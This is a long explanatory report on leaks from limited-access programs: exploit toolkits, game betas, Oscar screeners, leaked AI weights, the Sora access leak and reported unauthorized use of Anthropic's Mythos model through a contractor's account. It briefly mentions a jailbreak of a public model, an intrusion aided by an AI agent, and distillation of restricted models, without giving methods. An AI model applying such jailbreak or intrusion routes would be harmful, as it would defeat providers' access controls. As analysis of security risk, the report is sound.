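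A week after the sentencing, Google described an iPhone toolkit that some researchers think came from the United States. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits in the kit, which together could break into iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same code on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the full kit to steal cryptocurrency. The campaigns compromised at least 42,000 devices, according to a CyberScoop report relayed by The CyberWire.

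The evidence that Coruna originated in the United States is suggestive. Its code contains detailed notes in native-level English. In March 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a 2023 spying campaign that Russian officials had blamed on the NSA. Boris Larin of Kaspersky told The Hacker News (*Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks*, 2026) that shared flaws alone would not prove shared authorship, but that Coruna was developed from the Triangulation code and continuously maintained. His finding is stronger evidence of a link between the two toolkits than of an American origin for either.

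The fact box in the security company iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) lists the Coruna kit as built by the United States and later leaked or stolen, but the text below it calls an American origin only "very likely". Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole calling that origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet".

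Neither Google's report nor iVerify's summary names Williams or Trenchant. The dates and the Russian buyer fit, but Williams can be the source only if Americans built the kit, Trenchant wrote at least part of it, and that part was among the eight items. Even if each condition were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51%. iVerify estimates that about half a dozen iPhone toolkits are circulating on the resale market at any time, so there are other possible sources. Coruna therefore counts as a suspected leak, separate from the Williams case.

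Google could not establish how the kit passed from one group to the next, but thought its spread suggested an active market in "second hand" exploits. The timing fits that explanation. Apple had fixed the flaw behind Coruna's newest browser exploit in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. By then the kit no longer worked on up-to-date iPhones, so its holders had less to lose by passing it on, though it could still do plenty of damage to people with older software.

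### Three earlier losses

In July 2015, an intruder calling themselves Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of emails, source code and exploits from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and announced the leak through the company's own Twitter account. The next year, Fisher wrote that they got in through a flaw in a device on the edge of the company's network and then found passwords in poorly protected backups. Within days of the leak, criminals were using one of the published exploits against Flash Player, which ran in most web browsers at the time. Adobe released a fix three days after the leak. The break-in also exposed exploits that other people had sold to Hacking Team, so keeping those exploits secret had depended on Hacking Team's security as well as the sellers' own care.

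The NSA's loss did far more damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. It released a set of Windows exploits in April 2017, including EternalBlue. North Korea's WannaCry attack used EternalBlue in May, and Russia's NotPetya attack used it in June. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

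Microsoft released a fix for EternalBlue a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. Most of the victims had not installed the fix. Warning the software's maker can limit the damage from a stolen exploit, but it also destroys the exploit's value to its owner, so the owner has a reason to wait until the theft is certain.

The public does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Prosecutors won convictions against Harold Martin and Nghia Pho for taking large amounts of secret NSA material home, but have not publicly shown that either was the source. The files in the first release dated from 2013 or earlier, so the tools may have been out of the agency's control for up to three years before the release.

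Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that made the agency's hacking tools, copied the unit's backup files in April 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors said the theft had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. WikiLeaks published mostly documents and held back much of the working code, which may be why no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. The documents still revealed flaws, including one that Cisco found in more than 300 models of its network switches.

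| Case | Route | Time from theft to discovery | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Intruder | Unclear; discovered on publication | Criminals used its Flash exploits |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Possibly up to three years | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Vault 7 | Employee | 11 months | CIA lost tools and had to replace them |
| Trenchant | General manager | 30 months from first contact with the buyer | Loss estimated at $35 million; attacks not publicly identified |

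### How long a theft stays hidden

None of the four owners is known to have discovered its loss through its own monitoring. Thieves or their contacts published the stolen material in three cases, and the FBI alerted Trenchant in the fourth. Williams might have gone undetected for longer if his buyer had used the tools sparingly and resold nothing. His access to the logs probably also helped him stay hidden, because the company's detection system depended partly on people he managed.

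Delays like these could leave most recent thefts out of the record. If thefts happen at a steady pace, and owners have a constant monthly chance of discovering each one, with an average delay of 24 months, then about 63% of the thefts from the past two years would still be undiscovered. This assumes that owners eventually learn of every theft. The true average delay could be much longer, because the known delays come only from discovered thefts.

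Other governments can also obtain exploits without anyone stealing them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an NSA attack. The public learned about this three years later, and only because Symantec could compare the group's tools with those the Shadow Brokers had published.

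### Why four leaks do not give a rate

The four cases show that limiting access to a few trusted people is not enough to protect a valuable exploit. Schulte and Williams both had security backgrounds and worked on restricted networks, and each could copy much of his employer's most valuable work without help. Barring anyone from both copying tools and reviewing the logs would have addressed the weakness Williams exploited.

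But the cases do not show how often exploit makers and brokers leak, because nobody outside the trade knows how many organisations hold such stocks. The owners discovered the four losses between 2015 and 2024. If 50 organisations held serious collections for all ten years, four leaks would be a rate of 0.8% per organisation per year. If 500 did, the rate would be 0.08%. Both counts of organisations are guesses, and the four leaks are famous cases, not a complete list.

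The 6.9-year average exploit life in the RAND study measures how long the flaws stayed hidden from the public. An exploit could still have leaked in that time without public records showing it, for example to a second government that used it just as carefully.

Some attempted sales fail before any outsider obtains a copy. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a former employee of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group was accused in 2018 of stealing its source code and trying to sell it. According to Israeli prosecutors, he asked for $50 million in cryptocurrency, and the person he approached told NSO. Operation Zero, by contrast, bought from Williams for three years.

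## Leaks from pre-release software tests

Testers who leak early software usually do it for attention or out of curiosity. An unfinished video game that will go on sale within a year has hardly any buyers, whereas an attack that takes over an iPhone can sell for millions of dollars. Software testers also outnumber the participants in most other limited-access programs, since a game test may admit tens of thousands of strangers who applied through a web form.

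### How a closed beta works

Developers usually start with a small invited group and admit more people in stages as the software becomes stable. EA's *Announcing Battlefield Labs* (2025) opened sign-ups for tests of the next Battlefield shooter. EA planned to admit a few thousand players in Europe and North America first and tens of thousands more later, according to its sign-up text in The FPS Review. Starting small limits how many people can leak the roughest versions, but it does little to prevent leaks once the later stages begin.

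Companies know little about most of the people they admit to these tests. For a two-week test of an unnamed online service in October 2024, Nintendo offered places to up to 10,000 adult subscribers in seven countries. Outside Japan, it took the first people to apply, which does not select for people who keep secrets.

Secrecy terms vary. EA required testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, Hitmarker reported, while Nintendo only asked its testers not to share anything, according to Notebookcheck (2024). According to InternetNews' *Apple, Tiger Leaker Come to Terms*, members of Apple's developer program signed a yearly contract that let them share early software only with staff and contractors who had also signed it. A signed agreement gives the company grounds to sue, but suing a fan over a video would usually cost more than the company could recover.

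Developers can also mark each tester's copy with a number hidden in the program's files or a pattern on the screen. *Here's the Reason Why Battlefield Labs Leaks Are Always Recorded* (Co, 2025) relays an account from a leaker called Detcik that EA spread each player's ID across the screen, so faintly that testers could barely see it except in dark menus. According to Detcik, one copy of the ID moved around, and others stayed hidden in fixed places.

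Detcik told Co that the leakers were "all Battlefield fans" who meant no harm, and that their videos were probably helping EA to sell the game. This account is self-flattering but plausible, because leakers have little else to gain. One leaked video drew more than 100,000 views in ten hours, according to Insider Gaming's *10 Minutes of Battlefield 6 Multiplayer Gameplay Leaks Online*. To get that attention, a leaker has to post before release day, when everyone else can post the same thing.

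### Two game tests that nobody kept quiet about

The first Battlefield session took place over a weekend in March 2025, and footage was online before the weekend ended, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Huge Battlefield 6 gameplay videos have inevitably leaked from this weekend’s test*. EA tried to take the videos down, but new ones appeared daily. When some players wondered whether EA had dropped the secrecy agreement, the game's lead producer replied that it had not, according to Notebookcheck's *Producer wants Battlefield 6 leaks removed and NDA preserved for playtest*.

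A participant in Nintendo's confidential test posted screenshots from the test's app before the official start on 23 October, TechRadar reported. On the first day, testers streamed the game live on Twitch, YouTube and X, according to Hitmarker. Despite the leaks, Nintendo tested the same game again in the summer of 2025, with 40,000 places, and again asked players not to share what they saw, Bea reported.

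Videos and screenshots of a build count as "details known", not as a leak, so both tests belong in a separate count. The distinction may matter little to EA and Nintendo, since the look of an unreleased game is much of what they wanted to hide.

A later Battlefield test is harder to classify. Someone posting as Temporyal searched the files of a closed-test build and published unfinished scenes from the single-player story, according to Video Games Chronicle's *First look at Battlefield 6 campaign leaks from latest test*. This was another disclosure of details if Temporyal was an invited tester, but a leak if the build had reached an outsider. Either way, EA had probably sent testers material it did not mean them to see, and removing it from the build would have protected it better than any agreement.

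### Five leaked copies

Outsiders obtained the software itself, or the source code behind it, in five better-known cases.

| Case | Route | What outsiders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Life 2, 2003 | Intruder | Source code of an unreleased game |
| Windows 2000 and NT 4.0, 2004 | Partner | Part of the source code |
| Mac OS X Tiger, 2004 | Tester | Installable builds |
| Windows 8, 2012 | Employee | Unreleased updates and a product-key toolkit |
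| Windows 11, 2021 | Unknown | An installable build |

Only the Tiger case fits the common idea of a leak, in which a tester breaks the rules. Apple alleged that Doug Steigerwald, a 22-year-old from North Carolina, downloaded a build of its next operating system in October 2004 and shared it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. MacRumors' *Apple Sues Tiger Leaks* (2004) reports the lawsuit's claim that others downloaded more than 2,500 copies of one version. Steigerwald settled in March 2005 for an undisclosed sum and apologised. BetaNews' *Apple Settles With Source of Tiger Leak* (2005) quotes his statement that he "did not mean to do any harm".

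Apple also sued two other members of its developer program. Their free memberships gave them no access to Tiger builds, and Apple accused them only of passing the files on, as eWeek reported. The case therefore counts as one leak, even though there were three defendants and thousands of copies.

Alex Kibkalo, a software architect who had worked at Microsoft for seven years, gave a French blogger unreleased Windows 8 updates and a confidential toolkit for the software that checks Windows product keys. He leaked them after Microsoft refused to amend a poor performance review, according to IT Pro's *Windows 8 trade secrets leaker given three-month jail term*. Kibkalo seems to have acted out of resentment, but the blogger made money by selling activation keys on eBay, according to iTnews' *Microsoft leaker sentenced to three months in jail*. Kibkalo pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in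 2014 and received three months in prison, compared with 87 months for Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. The final judgment against Kibkalo ordered no repayment to Microsoft, according to The Register's *Windows 8 leaker gets three months, booted back to Russia* (2014).

The Windows source code that leaked in 2004 came from two versions already on sale, so it was not a beta, but Microsoft had shared it only with selected partners and governments. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) reported that the leak contained 30,915 files dated July 2000 and came from a Linux computer used for development by Mainsoft, a software company that had been a Microsoft partner since 1994. The security expert Chris Wysopal thought that someone had probably broken into a badly secured machine, eWeek reported. If so, the code leaked even though Mainsoft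 kept its promise of secrecy.

The files were a small part of Windows, too little to build a working copy (Directions on Microsoft, 2004), but they could still help attackers. Microsoft learned of the leak on 12 February, and four days later it was investigating an attack on Internet Explorer that someone had reportedly devised by studying the code (Microsoft, 2004). Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it used in the browser's latest version.

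Half-Life 2's source code leaked after an intruder stole it without help from a tester or partner. The intruder began reading the email of Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, in September 2003. Someone also installed programs on several Valve computers to steal passwords by recording what staff typed. The intruder took the code about two weeks before it appeared online, according to GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 source leaked*. Newell asked fans to help find the culprit, and the most useful email came from the intruder, Axel Gembe, according to Kotaku.

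Nobody has publicly explained how a pre-release build of Windows 11 leaked. Microsoft compiled the build on 29 May 2021 and it was online by 15 June, according to BetaWiki's *Windows 11 build 21996*, so the source had access to recent work. Microsoft's Japanese arm asked Google to remove a link to what it called "a leaked copy of the unreleased Windows 11", as IT Pro's *Microsoft fights Windows 11 leak with DMCA takedown* reported. This report therefore counts the case as an admitted leak by an unknown route, although some people suspected that Microsoft had released the build on purpose to stir up interest before the official announcement.

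### Oscar films, where someone counted the total

All five cases became known because they leaked, so they cannot show how often previews leak. Screeners, the advance copies of films that studios send to awards voters, offer a better record. The blogger Andy Baio has checked every year since the early 2000s which Oscar contenders' screeners have reached pirate sites. The list of nominees is public and includes the films that did not leak, so readers can calculate a leak rate.

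| Ceremony | Leaked screeners | Share of films checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 21 | 95% of 22 likely nominees |
| 2015 | About 12 | About a third of 36 nominees |
| 2017 | 14 | 38% of 37 nominees |
| 2021 | Not stated | Under 10% |
| 2022 | 3 | About the same as 2021 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0% |

The figure for 2004 comes from Baio's first count, which Blogcritics' *Leaky Screeners* reproduces. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* covers 2015, and TorrentFreak's *All Oscar Nominees Are Available on Pirate Sites* covers 2017. Some nominees never had a screener, so these shares slightly understate the risk to the ones that did. In one year, 14 of 34 nominees leaked, but studios had sent screeners for only 30 of the 34, according to /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before*. That made the leak rate 47% among nominees with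 screeners, compared with 41% among all nominees.

Studios sent most screeners on traceable DVDs. The Academy ended physical discs in 2021 and moved voters to streaming, and leaks fell below 10% at about the same time. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* attributes the drop more to studios' new habit of releasing films online soon after, or instead of, showing them in cinemas than to the Academy's switch, because pirates could then copy the public version. High-quality pirated copies of every 2021 contender were available before the ceremony, though few came from screeners.

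The earlier decline has a similar explanation. By 2015 pirates wanted high-definition copies, but most screeners were still ordinary DVDs, so pirates had less use for them, whether or not voters had become more careful. One Academy member received 68 screeners that year, and only eight were on Blu-ray.

A few groups also published most of the leaked screeners, so the leaks within a season were far from independent. Hive-CM8 released most of the screeners that leaked in 2017. The total for 2023 fell to zero after Portuguese police arrested the alleged leader of another group, EVO. TorrentFreak thought this was probably no coincidence (*Police Confirm FBI-Assisted Takedown of Piracy Release Group EVO*). But in January 2025, screeners of two nominated films appeared within minutes of each other, both apparently downloaded from an online source, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as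 Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025).

Most differences between software tests and screeners make the tests less likely to leak. A beta build may crash, and a newer build replaces it within weeks, whereas a screener is a finished film that anyone can watch. After *The Hobbit: The Battle of the Five Armies* leaked, people downloaded it more than 500,000 times, according to MESA, about 200 times the figure for the Tiger build. The developer of an online game can also block anyone without an approved account, but a film that plays on a voter's screen can always be copied with a recorder. However, a tester's copy is more valuable to the outsiders who do want it, because an unreleased build has no public version to copy, while pirates can get a film from cinemas, festivals or streaming services.

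### What marking a copy achieves

An identifying mark may trace a leak to the account of someone who wasn't responsible for it. Techdirt mentions a 2014 leak that investigators traced to a screener sent to the television host Ellen DeGeneres, but that doesn't show that she leaked it. TorrentFreak's founder told the BBC that awards voters probably aren't to blame for most leaks, because couriers, streaming vendors and many others handle screeners on the way.

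Leakers can also remove or avoid marks. Two testers can compare their copies and blur the places where the copies differ. Battlefield testers cropped their videos and filmed their screens with cameras, which blurred the hidden IDs. Some marks don't identify an individual. A leaked screener of the Japanese film *Drive My Car* showed the name of its sales company throughout, according to TorrentFreak's *Screener of Japan’s Oscar Contender “Drive My Car” Leaks Online*.

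Marking test material does not let a company retrieve copies that have already leaked. EA had a video with 100,000 views removed, but other videos stayed up. A Nintendo tester deleted the first screenshots, but another user had already saved them.

Marking can therefore reduce leaks only by deterring people who fear being named and by letting a company exclude leakers from later stages. The two game tests suggest that marking changes how people leak. Nintendo's testers, who had signed nothing, broadcast directly from their consoles. EA's testers, who had signed agreements and knew about the marks, still posted footage within days, though its quality was poor. The tests had different players and terms, so the marks may not explain the contrast.

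Neither EA nor the film studios appear to have published a measurement of how marking copies affects the number of leaks. The effect can't be estimated from the film record, because studios were already tracing screeners in 2004, when 21 of 22 leaked, and had no unmarked group for comparison. A company could measure the effect by telling a random half of its testers that their copies are marked, but the test would have to be very large. Suppose 40,000 testers took part, and 20 leaked in the uninformed half compared with 10 in the informed half. If the warning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 10% of the time.

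### What range the evidence allows

There is no complete register of closed betas, so nobody knows what share of them leak. Journalists mostly cover tests of products that many people want to see, and those are the most likely to leak. The size of even a famous test is easy to get wrong. More than 600,000 people had signed up for Battlefield Labs by May 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *EA says "it hasn't always" understood what Battlefield players want*, but EA had let in far fewer. If 3,000 people played in the first session, dividing leaks by sign-ups instead of players would make the leak rate look 200 times too low.

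When thousands of people can play an eagerly awaited game before release, someone is almost certain to post videos or screenshots. Numerous videos came out of the Battlefield session, and if a test had several leakers, a repeat would probably have at least one. For example, if five of 3,000 testers had posted footage independently, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of leakers would be 1.6 to 11.7, so a repeat of the test would have at least an 80% chance of producing one. The evidence is weaker if some testers posted only because others already had.

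The range for copies of the software is much wider. The film record is the closest comparison with a known total. More than 10,000 Academy members use the streaming platform, according to its supplier, Brightcove. If each film reached 10,000 people, a 9% chance of a leak would mean about one leak per 100,000 recipients, and a 90% chance would mean about 23. At those rates, the chance that a copy leaks would be between 3% and 50% for a beta with 3,000 testers, and between 25% and almost 100% for one with 30,000. The 10,000 figure is only a rough guess for the earlier years, and screeners also went to critics and other voters, which would lower the rate per person. The rate for a test of accounting software would probably be below this range, because few outsiders would want a copy.

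## AI previews, copied weights and unauthorised use

Many people test AI models through hosted access and never receive anything they could copy, unlike an awards voter, who can film a screener, or a beta tester, who can pass on an installer. Hosted users lose access when the provider closes their account, but anyone who receives a model's weights can keep the model for good.

Copying weights is quick. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to researchers in 2023, consists of 65 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone who can only use a model through the provider's servers can at best imitate it, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions this process,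 called distillation, as one way China could benefit from access to a restricted model. The imitation is usually worse than the original, and the provider may notice the unusual volume of requests.

### Three leaks of weights

Three developers lost control of weights that they had given only to selected people.

| Model | Recipients | Time to leak | Route | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
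| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | About 1,000 researchers | Within 12 days | Unknown person posted a copy | Released the model to everyone as planned |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unpublished | 7 days | Unknown person posted a download link | Asked websites to remove copies |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few early customers | At most four months | Customer's employee | Acknowledged the leak and asked for credit |

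Stability AI began giving researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, on 10 August 2022 and released them to everyone on 22 August. In between, someone posted a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. More than 10,000 other people, ten times the number of researchers, had been testing the same model through a chat server, but they couldn't leak the weights because they never received them. The early copy did little lasting damage, since anyone could download the model legally within days.

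Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 with no plan to release it publicly. It emailed a download link to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March a link to the full set of weights appeared on 4chan. Meta responded that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but it stood by its way of releasing models. It sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the files were also spreading through BitTorrent, which passes them directly between users, so no single host could delete them. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

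In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2. It said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama, so the leak was probably not the only reason for the change. Meta did not say how many of those requests it had approved, so nobody can work out a leak rate per researcher.

Miqu leaked from a much smaller group. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model under that name to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had finished training that model on 27 September 2023, the day it released its first public model, so no customer can have had the leaked model for much more than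 four months before the upload.

According to Mensch, the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where a file came from. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak to a customer, though Mensch did not say so. It didn't help Mistral get the model back, and Mensch doesn't seem to have tried. On the model's download page, he suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. He had a commercial reason to play down the loss, but Mistral had better models by then.

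All three leaks are confirmed, because the weights turned up in public, and all three reached the highest severity, "copy is public". A fourth leak, in July 2024, was almost harmless because the copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online only a day before Meta released the model to everyone. The uploader called the copy "miqu-2", and it is unclear how it got out.

### Limited releases that held

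OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. In the meantime it shared that version with a few research partners, and there was no known leak. In August, however, two recent graduates of Brown University independently trained and published a comparable model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of donated computing.

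In May 2022 Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a language model, on terms much like those it later used for LLaMA. No widely reported leak followed. Few outsiders could have used a stolen copy of OPT-175B, because it needed about 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, whereas the smallest LLaMA could run on one gaming graphics card.

Limited releases of weights have since become less common. Most developers now either publish their weights or keep them on servers that they or a cloud company control, so there is little recent evidence about what selected recipients do with weights.

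When model weights are kept on a server, their safety depends on the owner's security. NovelAI sold hosted access to its text and image models. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the company's code storage, and its image model was soon circulating online. Customers were not involved in the leak, so limiting their number would not have prevented it.

Anthropic had a milder break-in four years later. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes how outside researchers from a group called Cathedral got in with the help of an AI agent in less than 12 hours. They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between staff. Anthropic said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.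 No outsider obtained a model, so this was not a leak from a limited-access program, but someone looking for weights would also have to get into internal systems first.

### Sora, closed within hours

A provider can quickly end a leak of hosted access once it knows about it, as OpenAI did with its video generator, Sora. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access put up a web page that let anyone use Sora through their access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and publicists, and that it had to approve their videos before they could share them. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later. It said taking part had always been voluntary.

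The artists announced the leak themselves, so it counts as admitted. Its severity is "outsider can use it". Visitors could keep the videos they had made but not the tool. OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers 13 days later, so the leak gave the public very little extra time with it.

Sora is one of the few AI previews for which even a rough leak rate per participant can be estimated. OpenAI announced the testing in February 2024. If 300 people had taken part for the full nine months, the exposure would be 225 participant-years, and one leak would mean a rate of 0.4% a year (exact 95% interval 0.01% to 2.5%). OpenAI admitted the artists gradually, so the true exposure was probably smaller and the rate higher.

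These artists had a grievance and wanted to publicise it as widely as possible, so three hours is close to the fastest a provider could hope to react. Someone who quietly shared an account with a few friends could expect the access to last much longer, as seems to have happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The launch of Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally left material about the unreleased model where outsiders could read it, through a fault in the software that manages its website. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reports that the company blamed "human error" and acknowledged the model as a "step change". People who hunt for unreleased models learned that there was one worth finding. But nobody outside the company was able to use the model, so the severity is "existence known" and the event does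 not count as a leak.

Anthropic announced the model and its access program, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve names, including Anthropic, and adds "over 40" further organisations, which makes eleven launch partners and at least 52 outside organisations in all. In June Anthropic rounded its own figure to "roughly 50". Press accounts differ. The Next Web counted twelve launch partners "plus Anthropic itself", and Quiroz-Gutierrez gave 40 as the total. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that there were "roughly 40 more organizations" besides the named ones.

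The number of people with access is much less certain. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. That is his opinion, and neither Anthropic nor its partners have published a headcount. Thousands is plausible, since 40 people at each of 52 organisations would be more than 2,000, but a company could have restricted the model to a security team of five.

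According to Anthropic's launch page, many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. The exposure therefore started in March or earlier, and a leak on 7 April would not have happened on the program's first day.

### The reported access

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. The report relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

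One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group used that person's access and guessed where the new model was, with the help of information from an earlier breach at the AI startup Mercor. They did not need to break into Anthropic's own systems. In the terms used for other programs, this would be a leak through a supplier, with severity "outsider can use it".

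The group said its members were curious and meant no harm. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the person who spoke to Bloomberg said they had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. That is believable, because people planning attacks would have been foolish to demonstrate their access to a journalist. But the group's members would want Anthropic and the police to believe it even if it were false, and only the logs could show whether it is true.

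#### How strong the evidence is

The case still counts as suspected, because Bloomberg's source is anonymous and Anthropic is quoted directly only as saying that it was investigating. Several outlets added that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. That wording is the journalists' paraphrase, so although it sounds like an admission that some access occurred, Anthropic may not have made one.

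Even so, the group very probably did use Mythos. A live demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, although a reporter might struggle to tell one capable model from another by its answers. Anthropic did not deny the claim, though it could have checked its records and had strong reasons to deny a false one. It had said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release, and it was in a court dispute with the Pentagon that was partly about how well it controlled its technology. The evidence is much stronger than for the suspected leaks from Microsoft's early-warning program, where it consists largely of timing.

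According to the trade publication VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed in April how the group got in, whether the company had cut off its access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have answered these questions publicly by early December 2026. On its launch page, the company had promised to report publicly within 90 days on lessons from Project Glasswing and the flaws repaired, but that promise did not mention security incidents.

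#### What two weeks of access could be worth

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the group, but a hostile group could have found about 50 serious flaws in the same two weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 by early June, eight weeks after the launch. The rough estimate for a hostile group assumes the same average pace, about 25 flaws per partner per week.

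A handful of people using a contractor's access could hardly have found as many flaws as the partners, though. Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free use for the program, an average of almost $2 million per organisation, and somebody would probably have noticed unauthorised use on that scale. The partners could also search their own private code. But a single flaw is enough for an attacker if it gives access to the right server.

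#### What the case says about headcount

Lindner explained the incident by saying that "the more they add to this elite group," the more likely it was that the wrong person would get access. This may be true in general, but the incident is poor evidence for it, because access was reportedly gained through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, not through one of the thousands of people Lindner had in mind. The contractor would presumably still have had its access if Anthropic had admitted only ten companies to Project Glasswing. Film studios have the same problem with couriers and streaming vendors, who handle screeners without being on the list of voters.

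The group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models before Mythos, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. If so, the weakness existed before Project Glasswing. Those earlier incidents would also be suspected leaks, but they can't be counted because no names, dates or number of models are available.

The group may have first tried to gain access on launch day, when the announcement gave them a name to look for and a strong reason to look. Or they may have tried earlier, but the model only became reachable through the contractor's environment that day. In either case, the risk depended more on the day of the announcement than on how long the partners had been using the model.

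### A second suspicion, in June

Two months later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two newer models, the restricted Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Albergotti, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the government had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

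Accounts of the suspicion also differ in a way that affects whether it counts as a leak. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) took the report to concern the restricted Mythos 5. Fortune's (2026) account of how the order came about described a suspicion that the group had used a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic understood that jailbreak to concern Fable 5, which anyone could use. The incident would be a leak if a Chinese group got into Mythos 5, but jailbreaking Fable 5 would be misuse of a public product.

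David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly cited only the jailbreak as the reason for the order. The suspected leak has some of the weakest evidence of any in the programs considered here, with no documents, no demonstration and no agreement on which model was involved. Lindner had already told Quiroz-Gutierrez in April that if a random online forum had got into Mythos, China had too. That was a guess based on what a capable state could do, and it doesn't add to the evidence that China gained access.

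The order did show that the provider of a hosted model can't block only certain users unless it can identify them. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Most users went without the two models for 19 days. OpenAI had likewise shut out all its Sora artists to stop a few. A provider can always close the whole service, but if it does so to stop a leak, it also takes the model away from the defenders it was meant for.

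### How access to Mythos changed

Anthropic expanded the program after the April report. On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not describe the requirements or mention the incident, so it isn't clear whether the incident led to them. Requirements for partners would have closed the reported route only if they also applied to contractors.

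Anthropic expected the numbers to keep rising. In the same announcement, it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities. It also expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If it is right about other companies, a leak from the program would at most bring an early end to defenders' fairly short head start.

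Participants in the program signed a non-disclosure agreement, parts of which stopped them from sharing information about flaws with other trusted organisations. US Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to cancel those parts, and the company acted on the complaint, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. A bank that finds a flaw in software other banks also use can do little to help them if it has promised to keep the flaw secret. Such an agreement restricts what participants can say about the flaws the model finds, but it does not stop outsiders from using the model.

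In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three access tiers, and security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

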